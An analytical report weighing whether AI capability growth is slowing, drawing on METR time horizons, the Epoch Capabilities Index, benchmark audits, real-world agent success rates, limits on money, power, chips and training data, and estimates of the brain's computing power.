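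METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. According to The Information's account, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had estimated the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. However, the human times for the added tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the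 newest part of the curve is less reliable than the older part.

Measuring tasks by how long people take is a problem even for shorter tasks, because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

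The graph also covers a narrow kind of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share a result about software engineering as though it applied to knowledge work in general. News coverage often goes further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told its audience that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months, but the doubling was in the length of certain programming jobs that a model finishes half the time.

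### What the other tests add

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any single test by combining about 50 of them. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer program finds the values of all three that best fit the whole table of scores. Old and new models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test.

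On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score therefore rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. Epoch AI puts the recent rate at 14 points a year. On OpenAI's own version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

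Those figures are hard to reconcile with a slowdown, but they are weaker evidence that progress sped up in 2024 than they seem. Reasoning models arrived that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks suit reasoning models and show the differences between them more clearly, so the change of tests could explain part of the apparent speed-up. METR's graph also steepens at about the same time, but its test suite moves from very short tasks to longer ones at about that point, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

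ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with small interactive worlds whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and manages its memory. The lower score comes from a standard harness that is the same for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. Six months earlier, the best model had scored 0.5% on the standard harness, so the like-for-like gain is very large. Comparing 0.5% with 99.9% would overstate the model's progress, because part of that gain comes from the harness.

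FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra reached 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The correction could account for some of the gain, but far from all of it. The test can no longer detect further progress, so its scores will stay flat however good the models become.

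Flawed problems can raise or lower a test score. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, it found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. If scores on a test like that level off at 80%, the reason may be that the checks for the remaining problems are wrong.

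### A straight line and an exponential

ECI rises in roughly a straight line and METR's horizon rises exponentially, so one graph suggests steady improvement and the other an explosion. Yet they agree closely. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five more ECI points go with one doubling of the horizon, or

*h* ∝ 2^(ECI/5).

Fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year works out to one doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's latest figure. The two graphs show much the same progress on different vertical axes, and whether it looks exponential depends on the choice of axis.

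The time horizon and ECI are both fairly good at showing which of two models is better, but much less good at showing how much better, because neither measures ability itself. If the time horizon were a literal scale of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would implausibly exceed all earlier progress in AI combined, since METR's estimate rose from 293 to 719 minutes. The time people need for a task probably grows exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady gain in skill would multiply the horizon. ECI's even spacing depends on the formula Epoch AI chose, which counts a move from 27% to 50% on a test as much as a move from 50% to 73%. Another formula could fit the same scores and space the models differently.

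A straight line is also compatible with diminishing returns. Suppose effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows tenfold a year, close to the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, and that ECI rises 14 points a year. If we start at 1 unit of compute, the first 14 points take 9 extra units, the next 14 take 90, and the 14 after that take 900. Progress per year hasn't slowed, but progress per unit of compute has fallen a hundredfold. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found this pattern in research spending, where progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more than the last.

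### Signs of a recent speed-up

The strongest claim that progress is accelerating comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of the change.

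METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

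The public record is more ambiguous. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes the acceleration seriously but grants that someone who looked only at released models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a faster rate depends on unreleased models. The futurist Ramez Naam adds that much of Anthropic's visible gain came from catching up with the frontier, which one company can do without the frontier moving faster. A doubling of speed across the whole industry therefore remains unproven, but the dispute is over whether progress has sped up or kept its earlier pace, and none of this evidence points to a slowdown.

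### Real work is harder than the tests

The best evidence for skeptics comes from AI companies' use of their own models. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam examined a chart that OpenAI published in September 2026 showing how often its agents completed real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam estimated that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the July results were close to the average for January to July. The ECI rule of thumb predicted task lengths of about 4 hours for one of OpenAI's recent models and 11 hours for Astra.

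*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's follow-up with newer data, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The tenfold gap between an ordinary programmer and someone who knows the code explains part of this difference, but leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

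Yet the same company's figures also show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unaided success rates for longer tasks in March and October. If METR's curve is fitted to each month's pair of rates, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric midpoint, it gives rough horizons for both months:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
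| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two data points a month is very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% row extrapolates well below the tasks in question, although it happens to match Naam's figure. Still, the 50% horizon, the length of job that agents finish half the time, doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moved, meaning agents hardly improved at finishing short jobs reliably. This difference would explain why people read the same company's data so differently. OpenAI warns that its staff may have delegated different kinds of work as the models improved. If they now delegate harder jobs, these numbers understate the improvement.

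This bears on Marcus's objection to METR's graph, that a 50% success rate is a low bar. The usual reply is that a higher bar only delays the trend. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a gap of about two and a half doublings, or ten months if horizons double every four months. At 99%, the same curve gives a horizon of about half a minute and a delay of nearly three years. If the stricter horizon grows more slowly in real work, as it does in the table, the delay gets longer every year. Marcus's objection holds for any job where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot, but it matters less in mathematics, where a computer can discard the failures.

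Judgement is the models' other weakness. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

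Results in mathematics look completely different from those in judgement. Naam, though skeptical, says that narrow superintelligence already exists in games and is arriving in formal mathematics. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. That claim needs independent confirmation, but the contrast with judgement is stark even without it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, so rapid progress in domains where results are easy to check could continue for years without meeting it.

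Effects on the economy are also smaller than the test scores would suggest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and find customers, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps much. These findings suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful the models are, but they are poor evidence that the models have stopped improving.

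### How forecasts have fared

Professional forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

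People who expect very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, but the best model had about 75%. According to Naam, its original forecast also had models completing software tasks by now that would take a person several months, compared with about a week in METR's latest results. But according to thezvi, Greenblatt, who takes rapid progress seriously, expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% in 2026. That estimate looks low if METR is even roughly right about Anthropic.

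## Estimating how long the inputs can grow

Progress has held its pace partly because developers keep multiplying their inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each improvement requires more inputs than the last, progress will slow when the inputs grow more slowly, unless better methods make up the difference. The inputs that could run short are money, electric power, chips and training data.

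### A forecast from 2024

The most thorough estimate of how long the inputs can grow is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). At the time, the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and their compute was growing fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would take them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as far beyond GPT-4 in compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. For each of four constraints, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one developer could use for a single run, and how much training that share would support in two to nine months.

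| Constraint | Largest training run it would allow by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars it estimated the hardware would cost.

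The forecast has held up so far. Fourfold growth a year implied a training run of a little under 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, and Grok 4 used more than twice that. Training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Most companies don't publish their training compute, so someone may already have done a larger run.

### Money

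Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. In the first quarter, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Spending by individual developers is growing faster still. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

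The nearest constraint is cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or spend their savings, so they depend more on what outsiders believe about AI. However, Epoch's August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

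Spending can't grow 77% a year for long. It would rise from $725 billion to about $7 trillion in 2030, and by 2034 it would exceed the roughly $60 trillion a year paid to workers worldwide. Growth has to slow before then, as with Moore's extrapolation of chip revenue, and will probably slow much sooner.

How much sooner depends on what AI can do by then. Epoch AI points out that if AI could substitute for human labour, it would make economic sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that $60 trillion. If the models disappoint, investors could pull out before chips or power run short. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030*, which also finds growth to 2030 feasible, lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a change of pace. The financial limit is therefore hard to use as evidence that AI will stay below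 some level, because the limit depends on AI's abilities.

### Electric power

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate started from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Including networking, cooling and other overheads, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's, but Epoch AI expected fourfold better energy efficiency, a further doubling from less precise arithmetic, and runs three times as long. Together, these would cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

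It then examined whether a developer could get that much power. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the most AI capacity had a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single training run, it could use 8 GW.

The 80% looks too high. In later work with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI found that AI's power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A company that could spare only a third of its capacity would have about 3 GW for the run. But the 30 GW may be too low, because the calculation used the growth that utilities expected in 2024. Their forecast in the later work is that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

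Construction has kept up with the forecast that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible by 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of computing hardware in November, more than San Diego's average power demand. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

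For the longer trend, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used data on about 500 systems and found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 0.3 GW. At that rate of growth, the leading system would need about 0.85 GW in September 2026. The largest site at that date, Colossus 2, had about 0.95 GW.

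All the world's data centres together used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. The number of doublings that separates one site in September 2026 from that total is

log₂(55 / 0.95) ≈ 5.9,

so at one doubling a year, a single site would match it in the summer of 2032. This compares the site's full capacity with the world's average use, so the real crossing would come a little later. Nobody plans to build anything like it. Yearly doubling at a single site is therefore a phase that will end within about six years, and current plans suggest that it is already ending. The trend points to about 3 GW by mid-2028, a third more than the largest planned site will have.

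The calculation doesn't give a date when computing stops growing, because companies can build more sites and spread a training run over several, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. Pilz and colleagues also found that computing per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a site with a fixed power supply could double its computing about every two and a half years by replacing its chips.

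Generating the electricity is less of a problem than getting it to the site on time. According to Epoch AI, a US transmission line takes about ten years to complete, a new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. But turbine production is limited. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, told investors in December 2025 that its gas-turbine orders stretched into 2029.

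Developers can afford faster supply. Epoch AI estimated that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, even if AI companies had to fund the plants themselves. The United States has also built at this scale before, adding a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. A determined effort could therefore relieve the power shortage, but only for companies that order several years ahead.

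### Chips and memory

AI companies need chips to use the power they have. The standard unit for measuring chip supply is the H100 equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100 chip. The world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2024. By Epoch AI's count, suppliers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2024 forecast assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year while each chip's performance rose 44% a year. Together these imply growth by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year, so the actual rate is in the upper half of the range.

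Shortages of packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2024. Packaging joins processor and memory in one unit, and high-bandwidth memory is the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Etching the silicon was not the bottleneck, since AI chips took only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the company that makes most of them. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026.

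Memory production is harder to expand. Manufacturers had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory up to 2026, and much of the extra output came from production lines that had made ordinary memory, so AI competes with phones and personal computers for memory. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main makers, announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. Diverting memory this way helps AI companies for a while, but once makers have converted the lines they can spare, further growth needs new factories, which take years to build.

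Switching to a different chip designer has limited benefit. TPUs, the AI chips Broadcom makes with Google, also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Broadcom's TPU shipments did double in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total for a time by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Going from a quarter to all of it would be a one-time fourfold increase, equal to about eighteen months' growth at the current rate. Developers also need the same chips to serve customers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for inference seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a developer that reserves chips for a huge training run gives up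 sales.

Power supply would eventually limit the growth of AI chips. The chips needed over 10 GW at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If computing capacity kept growing 2.5 times a year and energy efficiency 1.34 times, they would need more than 200 GW by the end of 2030, approaching half of what US power plants generated on average in 2023. The world's power systems could conceivably supply that, but demand would multiply by another three and a half over the following two years. The current growth rate is therefore plausible for a few years but very hard to imagine lasting through the 2030s.

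### Running out of text

Text is the one input that nobody can order more of. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated when models would use up all public human-written text. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average text on a page, about 7,000 bytes, and converted the result to tokens at four bytes each. After allowing for uncertainty, their central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

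Only 10 to 40% of that text is good enough to train on, but a model can usefully train on the same text several times, which they counted as multiplying the stock by three to five. These corrections roughly cancel and leave the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach the size of the stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

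That assumes developers divide compute between model size and data to get the best model for the budget. Many prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it's cheaper to run. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter, the text runs out about a year earlier.

Training sets initially grew as predicted. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many, though some of that text was machine-written. Since then, developers have moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, which relies more on problems with checkable answers than on web pages. As a result, developers will probably run out of text later than predicted.

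One-off additions to the stock would add little time before the data runs out. Social media and private messages might hold two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using them all would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. It would also gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

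Images and video could add more, but nobody knows how much. Epoch AI guessed that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, which would add about 400 trillion tokens, but it considered anything from 2 to 290 possible. This uncertainty is the main reason its estimate for data spans more than three orders of magnitude. It's also unclear how much a model learns about reasoning from video.

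Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could remove the limit. It works because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model can write a thousand programs, a computer can test them, and the next model can train on those that pass. The next model can also improve on the one that generated its data, because a model gives better answers when it reasons at length, and its successor can learn to give those answers immediately.

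Epoch AI estimated that producing a training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. But DeepMind used roughly a hundred times as much compute to generate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go program, as to train the network.

The method is weakest where checking is unreliable. If nobody can distinguish a good business plan from a merely plausible one, we can't build a filter that does, and more compute will produce more plans that are merely plausible. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can also lose the variety of human writing, which is known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces this problem. The shortage of data is therefore a weak argument against further progress in mathematics and programming, but a much stronger one against progress in judgement, where models are already weakest.

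### Will growth slow from 2027?

Toby Ord gives the best reason to expect a slowdown soon. He argues that growth in the compute used for the text-prediction stage of training has stalled, so recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started small.

Suppose text prediction uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 10. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 1,100, which requires five and a half times the hardware. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord wrote in February 2026 that there was room for about one cheap tenfold increase, and probably a second, since OpenAI had already afforded a similar jump in compute for GPT-4.5. He expected perhaps a slight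 slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against his view. He also accepted that METR's time horizons could keep rising for a while, because that test takes little account of cost.

A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests instead that the stall came from a shortage of hardware for running large models. Running a very large model cheaply takes many chips connected closely enough to share the work, and until recently few companies had such systems. Developers could therefore train bigger models than they could afford to serve. If this is right, the new systems that arrived in 2026 allow another step up in model size, which the comment predicts for late 2026 or early 2027. However, it predicts that Nvidia's hardware for the size after that will arrive only around 2029, so model growth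 might soon stall again.

The construction schedule fits Ord's timing. From August 2024 to mid-2026, the computing capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months, but in June Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend around the start of 2028, when sites such as Meta's Hyperion open. If the largest site's capacity stalls for about a year while total capacity keeps growing, the slowdown would be mild and temporary.

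The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made a broader objection in her 2024 video *Is the Intelligence Explosion Near? A Reality Check*. She argued that AI needs enormous amounts of energy and new data, and that enthusiasts badly underestimate how long it takes to build the power plants and the robots to gather the data.

She is right about the grid, where ten years for a transmission line is a serious obstacle, but data centres go up much faster than she implied. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in 2025 that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less to build. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company built Colossus in 122 days after outsiders had told it to expect 24 months, though it started from an existing factory building. Supply can also grow quickly even when construction is slow. If every power plant took five years to build, a company that doubled its orders each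 year would still see its supply double each year, five years after it started ordering. The main drawback of the delay is that the company has to commit money years before it knows whether the models will justify it.

Slower growth would not mean that AI is near its limit. If spending stopped growing tomorrow, companies would still spend as much on chips next year as this year, and the chips would be better. At the rates that Genewein and colleagues estimated, cheaper computing and better algorithms would close a millionfold gap in about nine years, compared with six if spending kept growing.

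Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers find better ones by running experiments that need compute. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year instead of 3, closing the gap would take about 17 years. Most forecasts of superintelligence by 2030 would then be wrong, but superintelligence would be out of reach only if chips and algorithms also stopped improving before the gap closed.

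## Estimating how much computing a mind needs

The time it takes to close the gap also depends on how much computing a mind needs. Researchers usually estimate this from the human brain, and their figures run from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations a second. Even if available computing grew tenfold a year, that billionfold difference would move the date by nine years. Anyone who argues that hardware will fall short therefore has to say which estimate they accept and why.

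### Four methods

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) tried four methods of estimating how much computing would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can, given the right software. He first consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith's most trusted method is to count signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse travels to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. A simple model uses one operation for each signal, and he allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated. Computing whether each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which adds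 a similar amount. He expects the computing needed for learning to fit within the same range. The brain's other forms of signalling probably add little, because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common.

The second method starts with the computing a machine needs to roughly imitate one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole. Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second could do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output more fully need at least 10,000 times as much computing. Carlsmith used the same method, starting from a program that recognises objects in pictures. He had to guess how much of the brain's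 visual area people use for that task, and he calls his guesses "very made-up".

The third method starts from the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could do no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, and about 10¹⁹ with the multiplying circuits in today's chips. Imitating the brain might still require more, because nobody has shown that the brain erases a bit for every operation the computer would need.

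The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication rate, then assumed that a computer matching that rate would have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as large supercomputers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single V100, an Nvidia chip from about 2017, and found that the chip at least matched the brain. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

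| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication, Christiano | 10¹⁴ or less |

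Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He admitted that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

An estimate of the brain's computing power suggests how much is enough for a mind, but people often mistake it for the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. If you count its bricks, you know that many is enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

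### Dettmers's estimate, factor by factor

Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, arrived at about 10²¹ FLOP/s and concluded that machines were unlikely to overtake people this century. He thought that counting pulses made neurons look far too simple. A neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, and these can produce pulses of their own that amplify signals in neighbouring branches. In his view, a single neuron is therefore comparable to a whole neural network of the kind that recognises images. His calculation was

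8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹.

| Factor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | neurons in the brain |
| 200 | rounds of calculation per second |
| 10,000 | synapses on each neuron |
| 5 | recent moments to consider for each synapse |
| 5 × 50 | branches on each of 50 dendrites |
| 5 | recent moments to consider for each branch |

Dettmers called the result a lower bound. It leaves out changes in gene activity, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and signals that travel back from a neuron's body into its dendrites, which alone might almost double the total.

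Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that Dettmers had multiplied numbers he should have added. Dettmers's formula pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could process each synapse once, combine the results for each branch, and then process each branch once. That takes 10,000 + 250 = 10,250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250 = 2.5 million, or about 240 times fewer.

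Byrnes also rejected the way Dettmers handled time. The formula combines five past moments for the synapse with five for the branch, giving 25 combinations, but a program could instead keep a running summary of the neuron's state and update it. Most synapses have been silent for the past few hundred milliseconds, so skipping them saves roughly another factor of ten. Multiplying the three savings gives 60,000, close to Byrnes's own total of about 50,000.

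Dividing 10²¹ by 50,000 gives 2 × 10¹⁶, which is within Carlsmith's main range. Byrnes asked readers not to treat this as his estimate of the brain, because he was only arguing that Dettmers's reasons don't support 10²¹. The correction still changes forecasts a lot. Dettmers credited the fastest computer of 2013 with 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on practical work, 21 doublings short of his target. Dividing that target by 50,000 removes nearly 16 of those doublings.

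The timing in the formula also looks inconsistent. Dettmers chose five moments because people usually need 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames a second. Yet the formula repeats the calculation 200 times a second. Using 30 times a second throughout would make the total almost seven times smaller.

About five years after the essay, Dettmers went further and wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", meaning all computers except quantum ones. But he was using a strict definition, under which AGI never makes a silly mistake that a competent person would avoid. He said he would largely agree with a colleague's forecast for AGI if it could make "stupid mistakes" and only had to solve problems better than people on average. A system could presumably make occasional silly mistakes and still meet Bostrom's definition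 of superintelligence. Dettmers's 2025 essay relies more on the limits of chips than on the size of the brain.

### Simulating a brain and matching what it does

Dettmers also gave a general reason to doubt that machines can manage with less computing than the brain. Brains use a lot of energy, so over hundreds of millions of years natural selection should have removed most of the waste. He thought it arrogant to expect to do better when we don't know how the brain learns.

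This is a good reason to think the brain uses energy and materials efficiently. It is only weak evidence about how many operations a digital computer needs, because natural selection never acted on that number. Brains also have to grow from a compact genome and fit inside a skull, and evolution can only modify existing designs.

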